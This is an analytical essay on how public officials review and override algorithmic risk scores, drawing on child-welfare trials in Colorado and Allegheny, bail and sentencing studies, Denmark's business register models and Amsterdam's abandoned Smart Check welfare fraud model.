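The trial had no group in which the model decided alone, because the law requires investigations of some low-scoring families and doesn't allow them for some high-scoring ones. Grimon and Mills simulated one by treating the comparison group as if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores.

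When the team's decision agreed with the simulated rule, Grimon and Mills could use the child's real outcome. When the team had investigated a child whom the rule would not have, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation, which favours the model. For children whom only the rule would have investigated, they tried a range of assumptions about how much an investigation helps.

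Under realistic assumptions, officers with the score did better than the model alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's claim that the combination "would outperform" automation is therefore a bit strong on children's health. The claim has better support on who gets investigated, because using the model alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the unaided officers investigated.

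Another comparison, which comes closer to testing overrides, covers children who scored 20, the maximum, but whom the team decided not to investigate. Their later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams couldn't see the score, but only about 0.1 above when they could. So the children whom officers declined to investigate after seeing a 20 usually came to little more harm than average. The numbers are small (p = 0.070), but they suggest that the county would have gained little by requiring an investigation for every score of 20.

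### What this means for more complex models

The developers of Colorado's model also considered random forests and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees, but chose logistic regression because the alternatives took longer to run. They do not seem to have chosen it to make the model easier for officers to understand, and a more complex model would have produced the same sort of screen, with a number from 1 to 20.

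The trial is therefore good evidence that a score can be useful to officers who never see how it was calculated. The complexity of the model still matters, though. In a weighted sum that draws mostly on past contact with child protection, a longer record usually means a higher score, and an officer can remember that. A model with many interactions between inputs might give a high score to a family with a short record because of an unusual combination of facts. The officer could then learn much less from the list of inputs about what the score was based on.

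More complex models also tend to use more information. A language model could use the text of the allegation itself, and might well predict foster care better. But the allegation was the main information that the officers had and the model lacked, so the officers would lose that advantage. Grimon and Mills suggest that keeping some information out of a model may be essential if people are to add anything to its predictions. They didn't test this, since every team used the same model. No team received explanations of the scores either, so the trial can't show whether explanations would have increased or reduced the benefit.

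A second trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), had different results. It covered 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. Supervisors who received a risk score along with the usual records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services. Little changed for other children. There were also fewer later reports of maltreatment.

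The Northampton supervisors moved towards the score and the Colorado teams didn't, but both trials found benefits. How closely officers follow a model is evidently a poor measure of how much it helps them. The Northampton result depends on a weaker outcome, though, which is the number of later reports about a child. People may report a child less often because the child is now in foster care, and in Colorado the number of later reports barely changed even though hospital visits fell.

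### The Allegheny fault

In neither trial did anyone know which scores were wrong. In Allegheny County, researchers could find out, because of an error in the software.

The Allegheny tool fetched data on each family from the county's databases while the call screener waited. Some of these queries wrongly returned zero, so a family with several earlier reports might be counted as having none. The tool calculated a score from the faulty inputs and displayed it as usual. After the county discovered and disclosed the problem, researchers could recalculate the scores and compare them with what the screeners had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

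The screeners often did not follow the wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* looks at reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15. Screeners sent almost 60% of the reports for investigation when the correct score was higher than the displayed one, against about 30% of the others. They seem to have had good reason, since more than half of the underestimated cases they sent on led the county to provide the family with services, compared with 15% of the others.

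This is encouraging, but the displayed scores were wrong only in the sense that they differed from what the model should have calculated. The correct facts were still in the county's records, where screeners could read them, so the fault made part of a predictive output nearly checkable. If the model had used all the right facts and still rated a child's risk too high, the screener would have found no such discrepancy.

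The screeners may not have noticed anything odd about the scores, either. Someone who ignored the score and relied on the call and the records would have made much the same decisions. But the screeners didn't ignore the tool entirely, because their decisions changed when it was introduced. According to the 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a fuller analysis by the same researchers, the share of the highest-risk reports sent to investigation rose from 65% to 77%, while the share of other reports fell from 61% to 49%. Surprisingly, the rate for the highest-risk reports was about the same whether or not the fault had hidden the flag that should have appeared, perhaps only because their displayed scores were usually still high. But the tool may also have made screeners pay more attention to family history in general, much as Grimon and Mills think happened in Colorado.

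The 2022 analysis also found that the fault did not occur at random, so families with wrong scores may have differed from the others in ways the screeners could see. After accounting for the correct score, the type of allegation, the individual screener and the month, the analysis still found that the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low.

### Wrong flags and a disagreement about how to read them

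The evidence is less reassuring for scores that were too high. At that time, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close a report flagged for a foster-care score of 18 or more. Screeners sent 66% of all flagged reports for investigation, and 57% of those flagged by mistake because of the fault. According to the 2020 paper, this difference suggests that screeners could partly detect the mistaken flags.

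The screeners rejected 43% of the wrong flags and about 34% of the right ones, which gives a signal-detection sensitivity of about 0.2. That is far below the 1.1 of Ruth, the imaginary officer whose overrides made matters worse. The comparison is a little unfair to the screeners, since they could have good reasons for closing a report that the model had scored correctly, such as an allegation that didn't amount to abuse. The 2022 version also counts only 41 reports with mistaken flags, so the nine-point gap could easily be due to chance.

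The later analysis compares these mistakenly flagged reports with similar unflagged ones instead of with rightly flagged ones, which better tests whether a mistaken flag changes the decision. A mistaken flag seemed to make an investigation more likely, and those investigations were less likely to lead to services. The researchers treat this as only a hint of automation bias, which seems right given the small sample. The pattern also appeared where the county had made the model's output harder to override.

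The tool showed the screeners neither an explanation nor the values of its inputs. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggests that showing this information could have helped or hurt their review. A screener who saw "earlier reports: 0" for a family she knew well might have discovered the fault in the first week. Or she might have trusted the list on the screen and stopped opening the records, the only place where the right number appeared.

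Many of the screeners also had the advantage of having learned to read the raw records before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that the decisions of less experienced staff matched the tool's scores more closely than those of colleagues who had worked without it. This doesn't show that the newer staff decided worse, and the senior staff were also far more likely to send a report for investigation whatever its score. But if officers compensate for a faulty tool by using skills they learned without it, an agency with high staff turnover could lose this protection within a few years.

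### Did officers reduce racial disparities?

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied the same hotline and concluded in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that its officers made the tool's results less unequal. The county then sent the researchers corrected data, partly because the identifiers in the old files had sometimes mixed up different children. They repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table gives the new figures for reports where officers had a choice.

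| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Officers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The officers' decisions were less racially unequal than the tool's would have been. Part of the difference is because the simulated tool investigates more children of both races. But the 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* held the number of investigations constant and found a similar pattern. The tool alone would have investigated 66% of reports involving a Black child and 51% of the others, a gap of 15 percentage points. The gap for officers using the tool was 9 points.

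The gap with the tool was almost the same as the gap before it (first row of the table). The officers "reduced" the gap only by comparison with what the tool would have produced by deciding alone, which it never did. It would be about as accurate to say that they carried on much as before. The same analysis found no sign that they treated the score differently depending on the child's race, and the smaller gap came from the other things they considered.

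The age of a record can affect how much weight an officer gives it. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a post about the research, quotes an officer who thought that a prison term ten years ago had nothing to do with the family's situation today. That view is sensible when judging whether the child is safe this week, but perhaps less so when judging the two-year risk that the model predicts.

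A smaller gap is not necessarily a better result, because the families reported to the hotline may differ in risk. Accuracy might have helped to settle this, but the corrected data reversed the comparison. In the original paper, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the officers for 46.5%. In the extended analysis, the tool was right for 48.4% and the officers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which is more accurate. The reversal is a good reason to be wary of any claim that officers are a few percentage points more or less accurate than a model.

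*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) calls the situation in Allegheny ironic, because the county brought in the tool to improve decisions, but the screeners now had the extra job of making up for its biases. None of these comparisons counts the time this takes.

### How officers deal with a score they can't explain

The figures above don't show how officers reached their decisions. Kawakami and colleagues watched and interviewed officers in Allegheny, who relied on what they knew about the family beyond the data and on their own theories of what the score was good and bad at. The officers' theories came from experience with the tool, and nobody had a reliable way to confirm them. The officers were also aware of pressure from the organisation and of the difference between what the model predicted and what they had to decide.

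For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) obtained transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams discussed 207 reports. Some teams, chosen at random, could see a 1-to-20 score from a tool much like the one in the Colorado trial. The average discussion took about 12 minutes, and the longest took 40.

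When the score matched the team's view, someone would say that it made sense and the team would move on. The researchers found no case in which anyone questioned a matching score.

The teams ignored scores in the middle of the range. One officer called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another described such scores as useless. They had to decide whether to investigate, and a 12 didn't seem to favour either answer. This reading is understandable but partly mistaken, because the scores rank children, and the probability of entering foster care rises steeply only near the top. In the county where Grimon and Mills ran their trial, even a child with a score of 15 had an 86% chance of not entering foster care within two years. The Douglas County screen showed these percentages too, and as in the other county, nobody discussed them.

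When the score differed from the team's judgment, the officers usually explained it away. In one meeting, an officer guessed that the score would be 8, but it was 15. After a brief exchange about the family's history, the officer decided to "stick with 8". Across the transcripts, Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that a high score had changed. One team was about to close a report of physical abuse, but saw a score of 16 and reconsidered some unexplained cuts. The other team saw a score of 20 on a report of sexual abuse and contacted colleagues who were already reviewing the family.

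Officers had some good reasons for dismissing a score. They said that the model gave too much weight to old history and did not use the new report, and they were right about the report. Other reasons were guesses about what the model used. One team thought that a score was too high "probably because of the alcohol", but the drinking was described in the new report, which the model had not received. Officers also wrongly assumed that parents' criminal records affected the score. Staff had received three hours of training, but some admitted that they hadn't read the materials. A one-page list of the model's inputs, kept next to the screen, might have prevented several of these mistakes, even without an explanation of how the model calculated scores.

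The officers brought up the model's limits only when they disagreed with it, even though their good reasons for doubting it could also apply when they agreed. If a high score is unreliable because the model hasn't seen the new report, so is a low score that matches the team's view. The officers' selective use of these reasons is close to selective adherence, though their beliefs were about the case in front of them and often came from evidence the model lacked.

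### Why Douglas County and the Colorado trial can both be right

Eiermann and colleagues found no association between the score and the decision to investigate, and they suggest that officers' habit of explaining scores away may be why such tools often have modest effects. In a larger trial, Grimon and Mills also found almost no relationship between the two, but they did find fewer injuries. Someone who had only the decisions from that trial, and not the hospital records, might have concluded that the tool had no effect.

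The timing of the score may also have made a difference. In Douglas County, teams were instructed to reach an initial view before opening the score. In the trial county, an officer read out the allegation and opened the score, and then the team deliberated. If a score helps mainly by directing discussion towards the right facts, it will help less once most of the discussion is over. However, the laboratory experiments support forming a view first to avoid overreliance. The effect of timing is a guess, because no study has compared the two orders in a child-protection agency, but an agency could test it cheaply.

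The transcripts are also limited because the officers knew that researchers were filming them, the tool was new, and the county has since changed it. A larger randomised trial of the same tool, cited by Eiermann and colleagues, found that officers who could see the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-scoring children and no less likely to close reports about low-scoring ones. So the scores had some influence, mostly by making officers more cautious.

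### Judges

Courts have used risk scores and sentencing recommendations long enough to provide some evidence on overrides, but it is less favourable than the evidence from child protection.

The 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* describes a study of bail decisions in Kentucky in which the racial gap in detention grew after judges began to receive risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The average override rate alone would not have shown either pattern.

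The same paper describes a Maryland study of a fault similar to Allegheny's, in which officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh, but for violent offences they became more lenient when the recommendation was mistakenly too light. Allegheny's screeners, by contrast, corrected scores that were too low but perhaps not flags that were wrongly raised. Perhaps each group was better at noticing the mistakes it was more worried about making, though the studies don't test this.

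Grimon and Mills cite research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang on how well judges override models, both as a reason for concern about questionable overrides and as evidence that experts can partly correct a model's biases by using additional information. The two uses are consistent if some judges override well and others badly. In that case, a policy that gives every judge more discretion, or less, will suit only some of them.

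### What an override rate can and can't show

Agencies often have only one figure about human review, which is how often officers depart from the model. A high rate can look like independent judgment and a low one like rubber-stamping, but either conclusion could be wrong. If a share p of the outputs is wrong, the override rate is

pH + (1 − p)F

where H and F are, as before, the shares of wrong and right outputs that the officer rejects. Many different combinations of p, H and F give the same total. The table shows four imaginary reviewers who each handle 1,000 cases with a yes-or-no output. Omar is the careful officer from the earlier examples.

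| | Wrong outputs | Overrides | Correct overrides | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, whose model is very accurate | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Ben, who rarely reads the file | 100 | 10 | 1 | 108 |
| Omar | 100 | 105 | 60 | 85 |
| Carl, who overrides at random | 100 | 105 | 10 or 11 | about 184 |

The override rate alone is not enough to tell a good reviewer from a bad one. Anna and Ben both override 1% of outputs, but Anna's review is perfect and Ben's is worse than no review. Omar and Carl both override 10.5%, but only Omar reduces the number of errors.

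A low rate of changes is especially hard to interpret if officers aren't really free to disagree, as in Poland's employment service, where some managers discouraged changes. When an adviser left a jobseeker's category alone, the computer record would have been the same whether the adviser agreed with the category, hadn't considered it, or thought it was wrong but not worth the trouble of changing.

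Overrides can't be counted when a tool makes no recommendation. The Colorado tool made none, so closing a report with a score of 12 was neither following the model nor departing from it. Even when a tool does make a recommendation, an officer's agreement doesn't show that the officer followed it. Most of the Douglas County teams that agreed with the score had decided before they saw it.

### What an agency would need to record

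The simplest improvement is to have officers record a provisional decision before they see the output, at least in a random sample of cases. The agency could then distinguish officers who already agreed with the model from those who changed their minds, and check whether the changes improved the decisions. But officers may become attached to their first answer, as the Douglas County teams seem to have done, so requiring this in every case may be unwise.

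The agency also has to find out which decisions were right. Checking a sample of overrides shows whether they correct more errors than they introduce. To estimate how many wrong outputs officers accepted, someone also has to re-examine a random sample of acceptances. Omar accepts 895 outputs, of which 40 are wrong, so a check of 200 acceptances would find about nine mistakes. A benefits office that can establish the facts of a claim can manage this amount of work.

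Judging whether a decision was right is harder in child protection, because the decision affects what anyone can later observe. Investigators' findings exist only for the families they visited, and a child who was safe after a visit might have been in danger without it. Grimon and Mills addressed this by randomizing access to the score and using hospital records, which covered children whether or not anyone had investigated them. An agency that can't run a trial could still look for outcome data that its own staff don't produce.

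Estimating hit and false-alarm rates directly requires outputs that are known to be wrong. Allegheny had some by accident, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* points out that creating them deliberately in live cases would be unethical. But an agency could alter the scores, or the facts behind them, in some closed files, mix these with unaltered files, and ask officers to review them all as they normally would. Officers who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual, so the results would probably overstate their usual performance.

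Finally, the records should show who the decisions were about and what the officer looked at. An agency that compared override rates across groups at similar scores could at least detect a pattern like Kentucky's. A log of which documents the officer opened would help explain a low override rate, because an officer who approves a fraud flag without opening the claim can't have checked the flag.

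## How agencies coordinate builders, domain experts and investigators

An officer who spots a model's mistake can override it in that one case, but only the model builder can stop the model from repeating it. The builder seldom sees a case file, so somebody has to report the mistake to them. The investigator who follows up a fraud flag may be the only person who learns whether it was justified, and may learn this weeks after the officer has moved on to other cases.

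The Danish Business Authority, which runs Denmark's company register, built its use of AI around exchanges between builders, domain experts and investigators. *Challenges of Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box AI Systems* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2020) describes how it did so, drawing on interviews that began in 2018. Asatiani and colleagues continue the account in their 2021 paper on envelopment, which uses interviews up to October 2020.

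### Who does what at the Danish Business Authority

The agency has about 700 staff and a register of about 809,000 companies, which file about 292,000 annual statements a year. In 2017 it set up a Machine Learning Lab and hired its own data scientists to control costs and keep the knowledge in-house. The 2021 paper lists eight of the lab's projects, most of which check documents or look for signs that a company has broken the rules.

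Four groups share the responsibility for a model:

- Officers propose most of the projects and explain the casework to the lab. Once a model is running, they evaluate it, help to retrain it, and answer for whether its outputs are correct.
- The lab builds a prototype to prove that a model can solve the officers' problem.
- A steering committee looks at the prototype and its documentation, including a plan for evaluating it, and decides whether the agency will use it.
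- An outside IT firm turns the prototype into a working system and maintains it.

Officers are usually the first to see a model going wrong, so it makes sense for them to answer for correctness. But this requires them to understand a good deal about software they didn't write. An adviser from a partner organisation that helps struggling companies compared a data scientist's explanation to a lesson in brain surgery for five-year-olds. The data scientists had trouble too, because they had to learn from officers which facts a model should use. One of them called this dialogue the difficult part.

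Responsibility is less clear when people outside the agency use its models. The lab also built a bankruptcy prediction model that outside advisers use in Denmark and elsewhere in the EU. The agency takes no responsibility for what they do with it.

### A missing signature and a suspicious company

One of the lab's models is a neural network that uses a scanned image of a company's founding document to estimate the probability that someone has signed it. Nobody at the agency can trace how the model reaches an answer, but the officers don't need to, because they can open any document it flags as unsigned and look for a signature. When the founder phones to ask why the agency rejected the document, the officer can truthfully say that they checked and found no signature.

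Another model estimates the probability that a newly registered company is a vehicle for fraud, using the register, annual statements and VAT reports. An officer can't confirm this estimate by looking at a form, so the lab wanted a model that would show officers why it had flagged a company. It chose gradient boosting over a neural network, which it considered too complex to explain. A data scientist said that, in general, the harder it is for an officer to see the right answer, the more explanation the model's output needs.

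The rule is sensible, but calling the fraud model explainable is generous because boosted trees are hard to follow. The data scientist described models that give "some sense" of which factors matter most, which is much less than showing the whole calculation.

The agency doesn't seem to have lost any accuracy through this choice either. Gradient boosting performed best when the lab compared several models, so the case doesn't show how much accuracy the agency would have given up for an explanation.

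### Envelopment, step by step

Envelopment means limiting a black-box model's task, data, inputs and permitted outputs so that people can control it without understanding it. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Scott Robbins extended the idea to software from factory robots. Factories often paint stripes on the floor to mark a robot arm's work envelope, the area it can reach, and keep people out of it so that the robot doesn't need to recognise a person. Asatiani and colleagues recognised envelopment in what the Danish lab was doing, although the lab hadn't set out to apply the theory.

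The lab and the officers first have to agree on how to measure a fraud model's success. Choosing the model with the highest share of correct flags will give officers few false leads, while choosing the one that finds the largest share of fraudulent companies will probably mean more flags and more work. The lab settled such questions with the officers, since the answer depended partly on how much time the officers had.

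**Training data.** For both models, domain experts helped label a large amount of data by hand. One data scientist described a set of around 6,000 labelled documents, some of which the lab kept back for testing. The lab then asked specialists whether the mix of outcomes in the test documents accurately reflected real outcomes, and they said it did. This question proved very important in Amsterdam.

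**Retraining.** The lab chose to retrain its models in batches rather than let them learn continuously from each new case, so that a model changes only when people decide to change it. The drawback is that fraud changes between retrainings. One officer recalled a group of bakeries that had committed a lot of fraud, but looking for bakeries no longer made sense because the same people were now selling flowers or making computers. Officers have to notice such changes and tell the lab. One officer also said he understood the model much better after helping to train it and seeing its outputs.

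Another of the lab's systems reads identity documents from photographs that people upload themselves, often badly lit and taken at odd angles. It gave very poor results until the lab found that the software, which someone else had written, was sensitive to the angle of the picture. The lab now rotates the photographs before the software reads them.

Officers check the documents that the signature model classifies as incomplete and those it classifies with low confidence. With some models, including the fraud model, they can also raise or lower the threshold for a flag from the value the lab suggests. This changes the number of flags but not how well the model distinguishes between cases, so the lab needs to know why an officer moved the threshold. Officers can also mute a model. They once muted a model whose output was useless to them, and the lab took it down and retrained it. A team leader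 was surprised by how much this control helped officers accept the models.

A tester from the outside firm gave the signature model a picture of a wooden toy animal, and the model classified it as a signed document. The model had been trained only on scans and photographs of documents, so its output for anything else was unpredictable. The lab added a filter that rejects images that aren't documents before they reach the model. It also prefers many small, loosely connected models, each with one narrow task, so that a fault in one does limited damage.

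The toy animal mistake, which a tester found, also shows a weakness in relying on officers. The 2021 paper says that an officer always verifies a model's suggested decision, but the 2020 paper mentions checks only on documents that the model rejects or is unsure about. If the 2020 description is right, a document that the model confidently accepts as signed may get no further check of its signature. Officers would then be good at catching false alarms about missing signatures but unable to catch unsigned documents that the model accepted, even obvious ones.

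Robbins also proposed limiting the purposes a model may be used for, even when it works well. Asatiani and colleagues found no discussion of this at the agency, probably because the law already fixes the purpose of each process. They recommend a black-box model only if its opacity adds little risk to people's wellbeing, no law requires an explanation of its workings, and the agency can contain its effects and have people control its output. They add that an agency should first make a serious effort to find an interpretable model.

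### How much the Danish case can support

The researchers interviewed 14 people, of whom nine worked in the lab and only two were officers handling the agency's own cases. One researcher had been a consultant at the agency and then a doctoral student in a post the agency half funded. This gave him unusual access, including to emails and the code, but also a stake in the agency's reputation.

More seriously, neither paper measures how many wrong outputs the officers catch. The papers treat the models as successful because the agency put several into use, saved work and was satisfied with them. *How To Realize Efficiency From AI Without Compromising Control and Safety*, a short note by Penttinen, one of the researchers, recommends envelopment to organisations generally as a practical way to handle hard-to-explain AI. One agency's account of itself is weak evidence for such broad advice, though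 the individual steps are sensible and mostly cheap. The agency could easily test the signature model by having someone recheck a few hundred documents that the model passed.

### Three gaps between model, user and reality

The Danish lab and its officers spent much of their time correcting each other's picture of the work. Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability*, analyse this process with a framework that Kayande and colleagues proposed in 2009. It compares the model's representation of cases, the user's understanding of them, and the way things really are. Any two of these can disagree:

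- Between model and user: the officer doesn't understand what the model is doing.
- Between model and reality: the model is wrong.
- Between user and reality: the officer is wrong.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues treat the data scientist and the domain expert as separate users, which makes six possible gaps, including one between the two people. The framework is useful because closing one gap can widen another. For example, an officer persuaded by a biased model's explanations comes to agree with the model but moves further from the truth.

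The researchers applied it to three projects. An Australian state's tax office used a model to predict who would fall behind on land tax. An Australian hospital tested a model for detecting signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in emergency patients. An American conglomerate used a third model to check contractors' written safety policies. Its staff had to assess about 80,000 new policies a year.

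All three worked to help users understand the model. At the tax office, a business architect passed knowledge between the tax staff and the data scientists. Staff learned that a 90% probability of debt was not a certainty, and that they shouldn't let the system send letters automatically. The system combined a neural network with a random forest, and the data scientists could show which factors mattered in the forest but not in the network. Their explanation therefore covered only part of the prediction, and staff could easily have mistaken it for a full explanation.

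The conglomerate's explanations were better suited to review. Its screen showed whether a policy met each safety requirement, highlighted the few words behind that finding, and let the reviewer open the original document. This is close to the verifiable explanations that Fok and Weld recommend.

Some of the clearest benefits came from correcting users' mistakes. The conglomerate's compliance manager, who had written the criteria, took a blind test against an early version of the model, and admitted several mistakes when a data scientist pointed to the relevant passages. Nurses at the hospital had been treating a pulse above 120 as a sign of sepsis and a pulse of 119 as normal, although the risk doesn't jump at any single number. The tax office found that many late payers had been on payment plans and thought they still were. It also found that some people under 35 weren't answering letters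 because their addresses were out of date, so it started emailing this age group, and more of them paid on time.

Users corrected the builders too. The hospital's designers had assumed that nurses regularly walked round the waiting room to check on patients, as the official procedure required. The nurses were too busy, so the designers had to rethink how the model would fit in.

The conglomerate also recorded reviewers' overrides and comments and used them to retrain its model. This can make the model worse if the reviewers are often wrong. Only a quarter of the overrides made by Ruth, the imaginary officer, were correct, so a model retrained on all of them would learn three mistakes for every correction. The model and its user would agree more often while both became less accurate. A builder should check a sample of overrides against the facts before using them as training data.

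The study drew on 15 interviews with 11 people, and the hospital model had only reached the pilot stage. Most of the evidence that gaps had closed is participants' own statements or their acceptance of the system. Acceptance is weak evidence, because users who stop noticing errors also become more accepting. The researchers note that their findings apply mainly to organisations with a say in how their system is built. An agency that buys a finished product may have nobody to report errors to.

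### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to coordinate its experts on a harder task, predicting which welfare applications needed investigating, and measured the results. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes this work, based on a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

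An officer normally reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to choose which applications to send to investigators, hoping to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases.

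The city chose an interpretable model, an explainable boosting machine, with 15 inputs such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits. Gender, nationality and age were not among them. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the system in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another would investigate it, and a third would make the decision. Staff also had instructions and training to guard against automation bias.

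The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. The city responded to the council's objections by using fewer inputs and leaving out age. The council still asked the city to stop in March 2022, arguing that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council with "valuable input" on the design, which is accurate but incomplete, because the council's main advice was not to use the model at all.

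### What the bias tests found

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

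The city wanted to equalise the figures in the second row because they show how heavily needless investigations fall on each group. But an officer who reviews flags sees only the flagged applications, and a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants are wrong. To that officer, the model would seem harder on Dutch applicants, although among applicants who had done nothing wrong, those who weren't Dutch were far more likely to be flagged. Officers can't correct this impression unless the builder shows them the figures for all applicants.

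The city also tested its officers, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The officers were biased in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in its training. Among applications that had needed investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones. It did the reverse among applications that hadn't needed investigation. The model then wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. However, the gap between parents and other applicants grew, and the city hadn't checked for this. Internal tests suggested that the model was now 20% more accurate than officers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny.

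### The pilot and why it failed

In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The pilot lasted from April to July according to the register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model flagged more people than the officers had and was no better at picking out the applications that needed investigation. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

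The model flagged too many people because cases that needed investigating were much more common in its training data than in ordinary work. It had learned from 3,400 past investigations, and more than half of its training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while officers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose a model flags 60% of the applications that need investigating and 20% of the rest. If half of all applications need it, 75% of the flags are right. If only 7% do, then out of 1,000 applications the model rightly flags 42 and wrongly flags 186, so just 18% of the flags are right. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have been easy. A check like the Danish lab's, which asked specialists whether the test documents looked like the real ones, can reveal this problem before a pilot.

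The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Some of it could be chance, since the city had to divide a modest number of applications among several groups. The labels may also have been unreliable, because they recorded past officials' judgments, which the city admitted were subjective.

It is also unclear how well the city could compare the model with officers during the pilot. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the officers' selection, so the city could no longer compare the two. The published results don't show how many wrong flags the first employee in the chain caught, which would be the most useful figure for assessing human review.

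In early November 2023, an academic adviser recommended that the city abandon the model. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, he thought the model risked automating unequal treatment and that the city hadn't shown it was useful enough to justify the risk. The alderman responsible ended the pilot later that month. The project manager wanted about another year to improve the model. By the city's rough estimate, the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Officers went back to selecting applications themselves, with the biases the city had found in their work.

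Interpretability helped outsiders because journalists could make up an applicant and see how the model would score them. It didn't make the model accurate or fair, and the city found the main faults only when it counted results across groups of applicants.

The fair comparison for Smart Check is the Danish agency's fraud model, because the agency's signature model had a much easier task. Asatiani and colleagues give no error rates for the fraud model for any group of companies, so we can't conclude that the Danish agency coordinated its people better than Amsterdam did. We know about Smart Check's failures because Amsterdam measured them and let outsiders see the results.

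### Who needs to tell whom what

The table lists the information that these cases suggest people need from one another.

| Information | Who has it | Who needs it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known failure conditions, such as images that aren't documents | Model builders and testers | Officers | Knowing when to distrust an output |
| Data sources, their dates, and important facts the model lacks | Model builders | Officers and investigators | Spotting outdated inputs and not counting a fact twice |
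| How common the problem is, and how staff really do the work | Officers | Model builders | Choosing training data and thresholds |
| Reasons for overrides | Officers | Model builders | Separating model errors from other disagreements |
| Results of investigations, including those that found nothing | Investigators | Officers and model builders | Learning which flags were right |
| Changes to the model or its threshold | Whoever makes the change | Officers and investigators | Not relying on old experience of the model |
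| Model version, inputs, output and log for each case | Model builders and the outside firm | Investigators who reconstruct decisions | Establishing what the officer saw and did |

Officers' reasons for overriding a model are useful only if they are specific. An officer might override a fraud flag because an input was wrong, because they knew something the model didn't, or because they thought the agency was wasting time on small companies. The builder can fix a wrong input. A missing fact might become a new input, though Grimon and Mills suggest that officers add more when a model leaves some information to them. The complaint about small companies is a matter for managers, and retraining the model on it would quietly change the agency's policy. A short list of reasons, with space for a comment, would be enough to tell these apart.

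Disclosing too much can also cause problems, which is why Allegheny told its officers so little about its tool. But an agency can tell officers that a model has no record of recent phone calls, or that it performs badly on new kinds of business, without giving them the model's weights.

### Investigators who follow up a flag

An investigator who receives only a company's name and a high score doesn't know what to check. It would be more useful to know that the company's VAT reports don't match its annual statement, and the dates of both. The investigator may not need the score at all, and a high one may lead them to expect fraud and read honest mistakes as an attempt to hide something.

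Investigators then have to tell the officer and the builder the specific outcome of each case. In Amsterdam, an investigation could end in a rejected application, a lower payment or a request to correct the paperwork. If investigators report all three as "problem found", a model trained on the reports may learn to flag people who struggle with forms. Investigators also need to report the cases in which they found nothing, or the builder will overestimate how often the model is right.

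Builders can't learn which problems the model missed from reports on flagged cases, even complete ones. Amsterdam's procedure allowed staff to refer an unflagged application to the investigators, and each referral that uncovered a problem would have shown the builders a missed case. But staff refer only applications that look suspicious to them. To learn what both its model and its officers overlook, an agency also has to investigate a small random sample of unflagged cases, which means bothering some people it has no reason to suspect.

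### Investigators who reconstruct a decision

Suppose the Danish agency flags a company in March, refuses its registration, and receives a complaint in November. By then the lab may have retrained the model, an officer may have changed the threshold, and the company may have filed new accounts. Running the case through the current model would not show what the officer saw in March, so the investigator needs the original inputs, the model version, the threshold, the output shown to the officer and the officer's own reasons.

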